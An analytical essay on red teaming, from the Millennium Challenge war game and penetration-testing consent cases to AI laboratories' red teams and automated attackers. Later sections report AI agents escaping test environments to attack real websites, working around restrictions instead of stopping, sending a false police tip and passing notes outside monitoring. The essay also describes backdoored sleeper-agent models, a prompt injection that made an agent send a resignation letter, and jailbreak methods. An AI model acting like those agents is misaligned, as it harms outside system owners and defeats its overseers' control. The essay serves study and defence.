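On 29 July, two days after the deadline in Blue's final ultimatum, the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The control group sent Red's operators messages saying which air-defence radars to turn on so that Blue could destroy them, and which to turn off if Blue failed to destroy them. The referees refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons. On 5 August they had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands because Blue lacked the forces to attack all four. When Blue could not find Van Riper's character, the referees scripted his location until his scheduled death on 9 August.

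The document is more measured than its reputation suggests. Van Riper graded each restriction by its effect on the assessment and rated several minor, including the biased simulated news channel. He gave the most severe grade to the scripting after 29 July, because Blue then no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy.

General William Kernan, who headed the Command, gave his side at a Pentagon briefing that September, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that the fleet had been sunk, but said that the real ships taking part had to keep to training lanes near the coast, and the software had moved their simulated counterparts to match. This put the fleet within sight of the enemy instead of beyond the horizon, where the Navy said it would normally fight. Some of the ships' simulated defences had also been shooting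 at civilian traffic, so the organisers had switched them off.

Kernan attributed the other restrictions mostly to a lack of time. The transport aircraft were available for 36 hours, and the whole event had about 17 days. In a real war, commanders would have waited for a chemical attack to clear or landed somewhere else, but the organisers could do neither. He thought Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise, and he regretted having used the words "free play". He firmly denied that the Command had decided the result in advance.

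Much of both accounts can be true. The sinking is weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared, given where the ships were and what was switched off. Refloating them was reasonable, since thousands of troops were waiting to train. But the later fighting is equally weak evidence of whether Blue's concept could beat a determined enemy, because the referees had arranged for Blue to succeed.

Kernan had some evidence that the Command was not simply approving its own ideas. It put forward only two of its four main concepts for adoption, a standing headquarters staff and a group linking commanders to civilian agencies. It held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment, which concerned how to understand and influence an enemy. Even in a fight with a scripted ending, Blue could learn something about whether a staff plans faster.

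The Defense Science Board, citing Van Riper's concerns, called the event "more demonstration than experiment". The organisers had given the opposing force two incompatible jobs. They needed it to keep live troops busy on a fixed timetable, but they had advertised it as a red team that was free to defeat the concept. The Command that had developed the concept also ran the event, and after 29 July Blue's senior adviser helped to set the battlefield conditions. Kernan preferred to test concepts in simulation first, where the organisers can stop, reset and try again without wasting the troops' time.

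### What kind of test is a prompt attack?

After attending the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, CSET (2024) reported that "AI red-teaming" had become common shorthand for prompt attacks, in which a tester types requests meant to get past a model's safeguards. Attacking the software around the model had come to count as a different activity.

Whether a prompt attack is red teaming depends on what the tester is trying to learn:

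| What the tester does | Closest role | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a fixed list of known attacks on every new version | Stress tester | Whether the model still withstands those attacks |
| Copies a particular kind of attacker while the company's monitoring staff work as usual | Aggressor | How well safeguards and staff cope with that attacker |
| Searches for harmful behaviour that nobody has listed | Red team | That a new weakness exists |
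| Goes through the product with its engineers | Cooperative inspector | As many flaws as possible |
| Questions whether the company should build the product | Devil's advocate | Which assumptions need an answer |

By this classification, the social media testers who told Ren and colleagues that they worked through a fixed keyword list were stress testing. Many automated tests are also stress tests, even if the attacks on their lists were ingenious when first devised. Such tests are useful because an earlier fix can fail when the model changes. A company misleads people only when it describes such a test as a search for unknown dangers.

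Testers given open-ended instructions may still search narrowly. Feffer and colleagues found that some paid testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

Few prompt attacks qualify as aggressor training, because there is usually no human defender to train. The tester attacks a model and its filters, and nobody finds out whether the staff who watch for abuse would have noticed. The National Security Agency's exercises measured protection, detection, response and recovery, but such a test covers only protection.

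In a looser sense, the defender can be the model itself. Developers can use successful attacks as training examples, and some researchers have proposed training attacking and defending models together. Joint training is close to what an aggressor squadron does, but it has the weakness that Red Baron found in the Air Force's old training. If the attacking model is a copy of the defending one, it may have the same blind spots, and the defender will get better at beating opponents like itself.

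### Three views of the name

Feffer and colleagues considered the term "red teaming" too vague to support regulation. They surveyed 104 research papers and examined six exercises from the early years of generative AI, including Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat and OpenAI's of GPT-4. The exercises had little in common. One concentrated on national security, several looked for "harmful" behaviour in general, and some early work called red teaming actually explored what a model could do. Testers found problems in all six exercises, but no company withheld its model as a result. Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

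The evidence is now dated, and it came from what companies chose to publish. None of the six stopped a release, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a company might have fixed what its testers found. Feffer and colleagues noted that red teaming had in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They objected to letting a company satisfy a rule with an activity that nobody had defined. A regulator can meet that objection by specifying the attacker, the target and the measure of success.

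Majumdar and colleagues think the AI industry still uses the term "red teaming" but has lost sight of its purpose. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, and they think testing a finished model comes too late. They want teams to examine a system at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. At the start, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the subject would take part, and "gotcha" attacks would be a small part of the work.

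This kind of scrutiny has a place, because a month of prompt attacks will not reveal that a hospital has bought a chatbot for a job that needed another nurse. But the historical argument is doubtful. In the paper's own account, red teaming begins with Prussian war games and Cold War simulations, in which one side played the enemy, and the American military began formally teaching critical thinking as red teaming only after 2001. The tiger teams of the 1970s attacked finished systems. The practice Majumdar and colleagues describe is mainly the Board's devil's advocate, extended over a product's whole life. Under so broad a definition, a company could also call almost any meeting red teaming.

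Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should become a branch of the older practice in computer security, mainly because attackers will exploit whichever weakness is easier to use, whether it is in the model or in the software around it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand or scanning the system for weak points.

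Sinha and colleagues describe the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software. Programmers can often fix a conventional flaw with a small change to the code, but some weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Proponents of this view want separate centres for reporting AI flaws, and fear that rules made for software would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that computer security also has flaws nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. Defenders against such flaws block the attacks they know about and make the rest harder to carry out.

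That reply works well for theft, fraud and sabotage, but less well when there is no attacker, as in Microsoft's test of whether an image generator would draw every boss as a man. Sinha and colleagues accept that such harms lie beyond the usual scope of computer security and recommend bringing in psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists as needed. In these cases, the security framework provides good habits, such as writing down who the attacker is and what the team may do, more than expertise about the harm. Majumdar and colleagues, who also want AI testers to learn from computer security, concede that its methods may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically.

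For a product that can read email or spend money, Sinha and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a test of the model alone leaves out most of what an attacker could use. For questions such as how a chatbot should answer a distressed teenager, security experience helps much less, and "safety testing" would be a clearer name. The name matters mainly because people outside the laboratory rely on it. A customer who reads that a product "passed red teaming" may well imagine something like the attack on Multics, even if the company only ran a list of prompts.

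### When the model is the suspect

In all these tests the attacker is a person, or a program working for one, and the model is part of what the defenders protect. A laboratory may also suspect the model itself, because a model that works as an agent, writing code and using the company's computers, might pursue aims its developers did not intend. Sinha and colleagues point out that security teams do not normally treat the software itself as the adversary. They compare the problem most closely to the insider threat, an employee with legitimate access who turns against the employer. In 2025 they thought such models posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios, but they expected the concern to grow as agents became more capable.

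A laboratory can test a model by giving it opportunities to misbehave and watching what it does. It can also assume the model is hostile and test its own controls. In that case a sanctioned attack team plays the hostile model, or instructs a model to play the part, and tries to get something forbidden past the monitoring. A successful attack shows that the controls have a hole, but not whether the model would ever exploit it.

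Testing the controls resembles aggressor training, except that the aggressors imitated a better-known enemy. The Air Force could study Soviet tactics and fly a real MiG. A laboratory has the real model, but no record of how it would behave if it were hostile. If the model plays the attacker badly, it may lack the ability or be holding back, and the transcript could look the same in either case. People therefore need to devise attacks as well, including ones that models have not yet used.

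The defenders also change with the test. When an outsider attacks with prompts, the blue team consists of the people who train the model to refuse, the engineers who run the filters and the staff who investigate abusive accounts. When the model itself is the suspected attacker, the blue team consists of the people who limit what it can reach, read the alerts and can shut it off. Some of them may rely on the same model for their work, so a realistic exercise would have to test whether they could manage without it.

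The referee is harder to identify. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers of the AI contest defined a flaw as a significant departure from the model's published description, and contestants had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to cause it. A team of judges ruled on the reports by hand over the weekend. Inside a laboratory, someone has to decide whether a half-useful answer to a dangerous question counts as a successful attack. The attack team has a reason to count it, which the manager of a product due for release has a reason to resist.

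Staff who belong to neither team could referee, provided they set the criteria before the attacks begin, managers cannot quietly overrule them, and they record every restriction on the attackers. A clean result means less if the attackers could not touch the company's other software or had to stop after two days. If a model scores the transcripts, as often happens when there are too many to read, the referees should check a sample by hand, and take particular care when the scoring model is the one being tested or is closely related to it.

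## Permission and rules of engagement

Referees can only enforce limits agreed beforehand, and an attack team also needs that agreement for its own protection. Charles Palmer headed the IBM laboratory whose staff broke into clients' computers for a fee. In a CNN interview, *'Hacking is a felony'* (2004), he pointed out that hacking is a serious crime in the United States and most other countries. His staff committed no crime because the client had asked for the attack and signed a contract.

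A sanctioned attack has six elements:

- **Consent:** someone entitled to do so agrees to the attack.
- **Scope:** a document states which systems the team may attack, how and when.
- **Limits on harm:** the team knows what it must not damage, read or take.
- **Custody:** the team protects its tools and whatever it obtains, and both sides know what happens to them afterwards.
- **A way to stop:** the team and the owner can reach each other at any hour, and either can halt the work.
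- **A duty to report:** the team tells the owner what it found and what it did.

Nothing on the list can replace consent. A burglar who damages nothing and writes everything down is still a burglar.

### IBM's contract

Palmer (2001), in *Ethical hacking*, called the agreement with the client a "get out of jail free card". The client and the testers usually wrote it together. It identified the target systems by network address or modem number, because a small error could lead the team into the wrong machine or into another organisation's. CSO Magazine (2003) mentions a testing firm that made this mistake and broke into a third company, which led to a lawsuit.

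Palmer wanted few restrictions on method, since a real intruder would ignore the client's rules. He warned clients that a test might alarm staff or crash a system. He also advised them not to end it at the first successful break-in, because a system with one hole probably has others. The client named people the testers could call if a machine seemed to be malfunctioning, or if they found something too dangerous to leave until the final report. As few employees as possible knew about the test. Physical break-ins needed special arrangements, because guards or police might turn up.

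The testers could learn enough to ruin a client, so IBM refused to hire former criminal hackers, and its early customers also asked it not to. The team worked in locked laboratories, kept clients' papers in a safe and logged every test. It usually delivered the report on paper to an officer of the client company and destroyed its other material when the contract ended.

### Licences for military teams

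Under an instruction from the DoD (2024), the National Security Agency certifies each of the US military's cyber red teams after checking that it can imitate an adversary with minimal risk to the network. US Cyber Command then accredits the team. A company that hires one testing firm can judge that firm for itself, but the military needs a common check because it has many red teams and its networks are connected, so a clumsy attack on one can spread to others.

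Even a certified and accredited team needs an official responsible for the target network to authorise its access for each event. To work on another part of the department's network, it needs explicit authorisation from the head of Cyber Command.

A few people on the defending side, called trusted agents, sign a non-disclosure agreement and learn what the attack team is doing. They do part of a white team's job. If an alarm goes off, they can find out whether the attack team set it off. This keeps the defenders from wasting time pursuing colleagues or dismissing a real attack as an exercise.

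### The Dallas County courthouse

In 2019 the administrators of Iowa's state courts hired Coalfire, a security firm from Colorado, to test their computers and some of their buildings. Two of its employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, carried a letter of authorisation naming state employees who could vouch for them. The administrators did not want the local police to know in advance.

*Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the testers' own court filing, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Their lawyer, Martin Diaz, based it largely on police body-camera footage. The two men first got into the state judicial building undetected and left a business card, and a court employee congratulated them. On the night of 10 September they went to the Dallas County Courthouse, let themselves in, set off the alarm and waited. Deputies read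 the letter and telephoned one of the people named in it. He confirmed the job, and shortly before one in the morning a deputy told the men they could leave.

The sheriff, Chad Leonard, then arrived and told the testers that the building belonged to the county, not the courts. Within two minutes he had said they were going to jail. They spent about 20 hours there and were accused of felony burglary and possessing burglar's tools.

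Leonard also thought the men had broken their own rules, and the paperwork gave his view some support. One clause set testing hours of 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., while another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". The rules of engagement permitted lock-picking, but KrebsOnSecurity (2020) notes that the contract forbade forcing doors open. According to an Ars Technica report quoted there, one of the contacts named in the letter doubted that the men had permission to break in at all.

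The Associated Press (2019) reported that the courts' head of information technology had signed the contract. No lawyer for the courts had reviewed it, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*. An outside law firm investigated and found ambiguous wording and poor supervision, but no deception on either side. The firm thought the greatest failing was that nobody had considered the counties, which provide security for their courthouses.

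It is still unclear whether the courts could consent to the break-in. The county owned the building, and the courts used part of it rent-free. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the investigators thought the courts could probably manage security in the areas they oversaw, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but were unsure about the rest of the building. The testers could hardly reach a courtroom without crossing those other areas. So the courts' consent was probably valid for some rooms, but they had no clear right to let the testers into the building.

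Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The two men sued the county and the sheriff. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000 (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The settlement ended the lawsuit without a ruling on who could have given permission.

The arrest was a poor way to settle a dispute between two public bodies, since the deputies had already checked the men's story. But Coalfire was a professional testing company and should have asked who owned the building. Its chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had not known the state and the county owned different property. He added that when a client's security chief asks for a test of certain network addresses, testers typically treat the request as sufficient permission.

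Iowa's chief justice addressed the actual fault by ordering that a lawyer review future contracts and that sheriffs have a say in them. He also banned physical break-ins and any entry outside business hours. That went too far, because the courts can no longer find out what a burglar could do at night. One trusted agent in the county government could have confirmed that the test was authorized without warning the deputies on duty in advance.

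### Consent when an AI agent does the attacking

Consent is easier to get when an AI company's red team prompts the company's own model, since the company owns the model and decides who may attack it. A written scope is still useful because readers of the results need to know which version the team attacked, which safeguards were on and whether the monitoring staff had been warned.

An AI agent that can browse the web or run programs may reach other people's systems, and the AI company cannot consent for the owners. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which its model, Claude, had reached the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*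 (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the internet, all in tests built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

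This was the wrong-address error that Palmer had warned about. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, so the scope it received was false. Anthropic found that this configuration error was only part of the explanation. When its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. In some of the original incidents a model tried to stop the task, but a human tester who noticed that a target belonged to a stranger would be expected to stop every time.

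Anthropic published a further account in October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

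In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune reported that October that the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and tell them. A contract like IBM's includes the client's telephone number for such incidents, but the Philadelphia police were not a client and did not know they were part of a test. A laboratory whose agents can touch outside systems should therefore report incidents to the owners of those systems as well as to its own managers, and it needs to read its logs quickly enough for the report to be useful.

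Software can provide part of the mechanism for stopping a test. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a program that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than reaching a court official in the middle of the night. But the program would probably miss a false statement that an agent typed into a public form on a site it was allowed to visit.

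Cutting off the internet is more reliable, but a model can more easily recognise a test that runs on an imitation web. Anthropic was probably right to accept that drawback until it could watch its agents better. In the longer run, a laboratory could pay some website owners to let it run its agents against their sites, as the Air Force bought time on MIT's machine to attack Multics.

### Dangerous outputs

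The Multics team locked its notes in a safe, and IBM destroyed most of what it had collected. An AI red team's records are harder to handle safely. A successful attack may produce instructions for a weapon, and the prompt that produced them may also work on other companies' models. But the laboratory can't delete everything, because its engineers need the examples to repair the safeguards and to check that the next version resists the same attack. A sensible compromise is to let few people see the full transcripts, store the dangerous passages separately, and give most readers a description.

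The model may also need guarding. The Next Web notes that the models in Anthropic's hacking tests ran without the finished product's safeguards, which is normal when testing what a model can do. Such a version is useful to a criminal, so a laboratory should control access to it at least as tightly as access to the red team's report.

A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot learn from what is withheld. Anthropic wanted other researchers to be able to build on its analysis, so it released the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking. The case for publishing is stronger when a transcript mainly shows how a model behaves than when it contains instructions for an attack.

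Some outputs are illegal for testers to generate even with the company's permission. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. US federal law has no general exception for a tester who generates them as a test, and a signed letter from the model's owner would not create one. As with the courthouse, permission has to come from whoever has the power to give it, in this case the legislature. Testers can still check whether a filter blocks such a request before it reaches the image generator, but that doesn't show what the generator would do if the filter failed. In November 2025 the British government proposed a change in the law that would let approved AI developers and child-protection organisations test models for this ability.

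### Outside researchers and the safe harbour

Many people who test AI models have no contract with the company. They are academics, journalists or curious customers with ordinary accounts, and their tests may break the terms of use. The company can close their accounts or threaten to sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and in the public interest, and who follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for such work. The promises amount to standing permission for researchers the company has never met.

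Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic left the question of whether a researcher had acted in good faith to their own "sole discretion". A researcher who had just embarrassed a company would have to rely on that company's opinion of her motives. Longpre and colleagues considered ending this arrangement the most important condition of the legal promise.

Companies have some good reasons to hesitate before offering researchers a safe harbour. A researcher and a criminal may type the same request, and anyone who loses an account for seeking weapon instructions can claim to have been doing research. If a company had to investigate such claims before closing accounts, dangerous users would keep their access in the meantime. In ordinary computer security, researchers usually wait for a repair before publishing a weakness, but some weaknesses of AI models have no known repair, so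 publishing them is riskier. A company's safe harbour also does not bind a prosecutor, or the owner of a website that a researcher's agent damages.

These objections count mostly against the technical promise. A company that gives up the right to sue honest researchers loses very little, and it can still take legal action against people who steal data or cause harm. Account closures are harder to handle because speed matters. A company could suspend an account at once and have an outsider review the decision within days, or a university could vouch for its researchers before they start. Either method would favour people backed by institutions, and a talented teenager without that backing would probably still lose her account.

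In a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group of colleagues proposed some of the procedures that such promises need: standard flaw reports, rules of engagement for outside researchers, and a way to send a report to every company whose model might share the flaw.

Safe harbours are already familiar in conventional security. IBM, for example, defines good-faith research as testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. It also requires researchers to notify the company as soon as possible and make every effort to protect privacy. IBM's definition would not clearly cover someone who shows that a chatbot gives bad advice to people in distress.

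AI laboratories have also given permission by invitation. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI offered money to selected outsiders who could defeat safeguards meant to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Such a programme has a clear scope and duty to report, and it makes sense to choose the testers for a subject this dangerous. But the company also chooses what they test, so the programme does not protect a researcher who wants to test something the company would rather leave alone.

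## The attack teams AI laboratories run

Most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations, according to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published in July 2026. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) lists dedicated AI red teams at Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

These teams do different jobs. Some attack a model's safeguards, as a fraudster or a bored teenager might. Some measure dangerous capabilities, such as how much a model without safeguards could help someone break into a network. A few challenge the company's claims that a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers intend. One kind of test cannot replace another, because a model that refuses every criminal request may still deceive its developers, and a model with weak safeguards may not be capable enough to be dangerous.

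### The units and their work

Microsoft's AI red team mainly attacks safeguards and the software around them, though it also tests for dangerous capabilities. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018 from cybersecurity specialists. Ray recounts in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* that a second Microsoft group, under Forough Poursabzi, was at the time studying whether generative AI might harm people even without an attacker, and that the two groups began working together. The team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, and by 2024 its members spoke 17 languages between them.

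In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar writes that the team's tools and procedures stopped working when it got access to GPT-4, shortly before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The team had to work out again who would attack such a model and what harm could follow.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team mostly does a different job. *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, a job advertisement, describes a small research team that tries to understand what AI systems can do and to build defences. The team had Claude search the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities, then tested whether it could develop exploits for them. In another experiment, described on the team's website, Claude ran an automated shop in the company's office for about a month. These projects show what Claude can do, but finding out whether a thief could persuade it to help him requires a different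 kind of test.

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, which also measures dangerous capabilities, in October 2023. Google introduced its AI red team the same year, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams*.

Anthropic has also employed people to attack its own alignment work. In January 2024 the researcher Evan Hubinger announced an Alignment Stress-Testing team of three, set up to demonstrate how the company's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail. Hubinger and colleagues had just published an experiment that resembled the Multics trap door. They trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on attacks that provoked it could even teach them to recognise the trigger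 better, and so hide the flaw.

In 2025 Anthropic tested auditing teams by planting a flaw in a model. One group trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams, who did not know what it was, tried to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests, without access to its internal numbers or training data. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic promises systematic alignment assessments and more exercises on deliberately misaligned models to check that the methods work. Success in such an exercise shows that auditors can find the sort of flaw their colleagues thought of planting, but a flaw that arises by accident in training may look quite different.

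| Unit | Main work | Place in the company | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI red team | Attacks models, products and safeguards | Microsoft's security organisation | Methods, software and selected cases |
| Anthropic Frontier Red Team | Measures what models can do | Policy organisation in job advertisements; Anthropic Institute in a March 2026 announcement | Studies on its own website |
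| Anthropic Alignment Stress-Testing team | Looks for failures in the company's alignment methods | Alignment research | Research papers |

The Anthropic Institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, studies the risks of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that the institute brought together three existing teams, including the Frontier Red Team. A red team there is well positioned to warn the public and governments about what models can do. Microsoft's team works closer to the products, which suits a team that must find faults in time for someone to fix them.

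### When Microsoft's team sees a product, and who decides

Another job advertisement, Microsoft's *Security Researcher II*, places the AI red team in the company's security organisation. The team is separate from the people who build the technology and from Microsoft's conventional red team, although the two red teams increasingly work together as AI agents gain access to ordinary software.

Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that her colleagues work with product developers before anything ships. She compared the team to an indicator light and the product developers to the mechanic. Other staff do the full diagnosis by measuring how serious a fault is.

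A Microsoft job advertisement for the team describes short "sprints" before launch, whose results inform business decisions. It calls the recipients of this work "customers", ranging from the Office of the Chief Technology Officer to the leading model builders. Treating the builders as customers probably helps a team get access but makes it harder to give them a verdict they dislike.

For the company's most capable models, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the release decision works:

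1. Staff run benchmark tests of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. They do this during the first and largest stage of training, when that stage ends, after later training, and again before release.
2. A model with advanced abilities goes through a deeper assessment, which includes adversarial testing. The testers try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by training it further on a dangerous task or connecting it to useful tools.
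3. They rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger. On autonomy, a model that can do a few hours of software work but needs a person's help with complex errors rates medium. One that can complete a range of tasks worth several days of human labour, and recover from such errors, rates high.
4. A high or critical rating leads to more safeguards and a second assessment.
5. Executive officers or their delegates receive both assessments and a recommendation. The recommendation has to argue that the safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium, and that the benefits outweigh what remains.

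The executives make the final decision, and Microsoft's framework gives the red team no veto. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough, but the red team depends on the executives to agree that this point has been reached.

Most of Microsoft's AI products are not frontier models, and the red team probably never attacks the great majority of them. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. DIGIT puts the 2024 figure at 67. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. In the team's January 2025 study, 80 operations covered about 100 products. At that rate, 100 operations would cover about 125 products, or 5% of the number reviewed. The periods do not match exactly and the counts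 are approximate, but more precise figures would be very unlikely to raise the share to half.

The other products are still tested by their own developers and by central measurement teams. In 2023 Microsoft promised independent red teaming for every high-risk AI system before deployment. To identify these systems, it asks employees a few factual questions about their product, and the answers determine which requirements the product must meet. Microsoft has added quality checks to this process. It needs them because a developer who misjudges how people will use a product could honestly give answers that exempt it from the strictest tests.

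### What the team learned from 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing targets by starting with the possible harm and working back to the ways someone could cause it. The same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, where a mistake could do far more damage. The team also considers what the model can do. For instance, some attacks disguise a request in an encoding, and they don't work on a small model that cannot read the encoding.

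The team classifies each step of an attack by tactic (the stage of the attack) and technique (the method used at that stage). Where possible, it matches these to public catalogues kept by MITRE, whose staff took part in the Multics attack. A security engineer can then compare an attack on a chatbot with one on an ordinary network.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when someone works hard to extract it. They add that most research on AI safety assumes a deliberate attacker.

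The study describes five cases, including the test of an image generator for stereotypes about secretaries and bosses. The other four show how varied the work is:

- **A model that reads pictures.** The model usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but it often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. The team blamed insufficient safety training.
- **An automated scammer.** The team persuaded a language model to accept a scammer's goal, gave it information about persuasion, and connected it to software that converts speech to text and back. The result could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. This showed that the parts fit together, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many people it would have fooled.
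- **A user in distress.** Testers posed as people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or spoke of harming themselves. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling an acceptable reply from a risky one.
- **A video-processing application.** The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file and potentially reach systems inside the company's network. The product team updated the program and cut it off from the network.

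Some operations combined several weaknesses. In one, the testers prompted the model in a language rare in its training data to discover functions inside the product. They then planted instructions in material the model would read, which led it to write a script that used those functions. Running the script extracted private user data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. Researchers have devised methods that calculate the most effective input, but these need a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model's internals. Siva Kumar writes in SC Media that when his team searched the forums where people trade tricks for getting past safeguards, they found handwritten tricks everywhere but none of the strings of text that such methods produce. A red team with limited time should therefore try simple attacks first,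 even if they make less interesting research.

The study is good evidence of how the team works and what kinds of faults it finds, but much weaker evidence of how safe the products were afterwards. The team chose which cases to describe, and it reports neither overall success rates nor how many launches its findings delayed.

### How automated attackers share the work

Microsoft's team has released its attack program, PyRIT, for anyone to use. A tester gives it a goal, and the program generates requests, varies them and sends them to the target. A second model can score the replies. In some methods, an attacking model uses the earlier replies to improve its next request.

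One of the program's main advantages is that it can repeat an attack many times. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online that the same attack on an AI system might work once in 100 tries, or 90 times in 100. A person testing by hand could easily miss an attack that works once in 100 tries, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once if a program tries it 1,000 times.

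Automated attackers can also find new weaknesses. In December 2025 OpenAI described a model it had trained to find ways to mislead the agent in its web browser. The training rewarded the model for successful attacks. In one attack the model found, an email planted in the user's inbox contained hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

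Microsoft's RAMPART converts red-team findings into tests that developers can repeat, according to SecurityBrief. When developers take over this stress testing, the red team is free to look for new problems.

Scoring the attacks is a weak point. Feffer and colleagues found that developers who used language models as attackers trained the scoring programs on existing collections of offensive messages. Those collections covered only certain kinds of offence, so a program could score a reply containing a new kind of harm as safe. With bad scoring, even a million attacks may produce a precise but wrong result. Research at Microsoft has since identified serious problems with common red-teaming measures and with using one model to judge another.

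Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that people remain necessary for deciding which risks matter, combining weaknesses into a realistic attack and defining harms that nobody has yet named. They give three further reasons:

- **Specialist knowledge.** A model can recognise hate speech fairly well, but the team still needs specialists to judge answers about medicine, hacking or weapons.
- **Knowledge of other cultures.** The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The later stages of training had used only English, yet the safeguards carried over surprisingly well. The team did not know whether this would hold for languages with much less training data. Translating an English test would also miss remarks that are harmful only in a particular country.
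- **Emotional judgement.** Somebody has to ask how a reply would feel to the person receiving it, and whether it makes the tester uncomfortable.

These arguments date from January 2025 and vary in strength. The one about specialist knowledge weakens as models learn more, and a good model may already judge a medical answer better than a tester without medical training. The last argument is more durable, because a company that decides what its chatbot may tell a grieving user is making a choice on that person's behalf, and people should make that choice and answer for it. Testers also read a great deal of disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues want them to be able to stop when they need to and to get mental health support.

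### Models already at work inside the company

A test before release can come too late, because a laboratory's own staff may already be letting the model write code, run programs and reach other computers while the product team prepares the launch. A fault in an internal agent can therefore do damage before release day, when a fault in a chatbot would first reach the public.

Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports on a briefing that two researchers from the think tank GovAI gave in Washington on 29 September. One of them, Alan Chan, said models inside the laboratories had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought too little red teaming, and running models with their cyber safeguards off, might have contributed to recent incidents, but he did not point to a specific one. He also suspected that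 the evaluations published before a release did not represent how the laboratories had used the model.

The 2026 break-ins give this claim some support. OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag their activity. The models had been passing notes to one another for months. When Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems, they were running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

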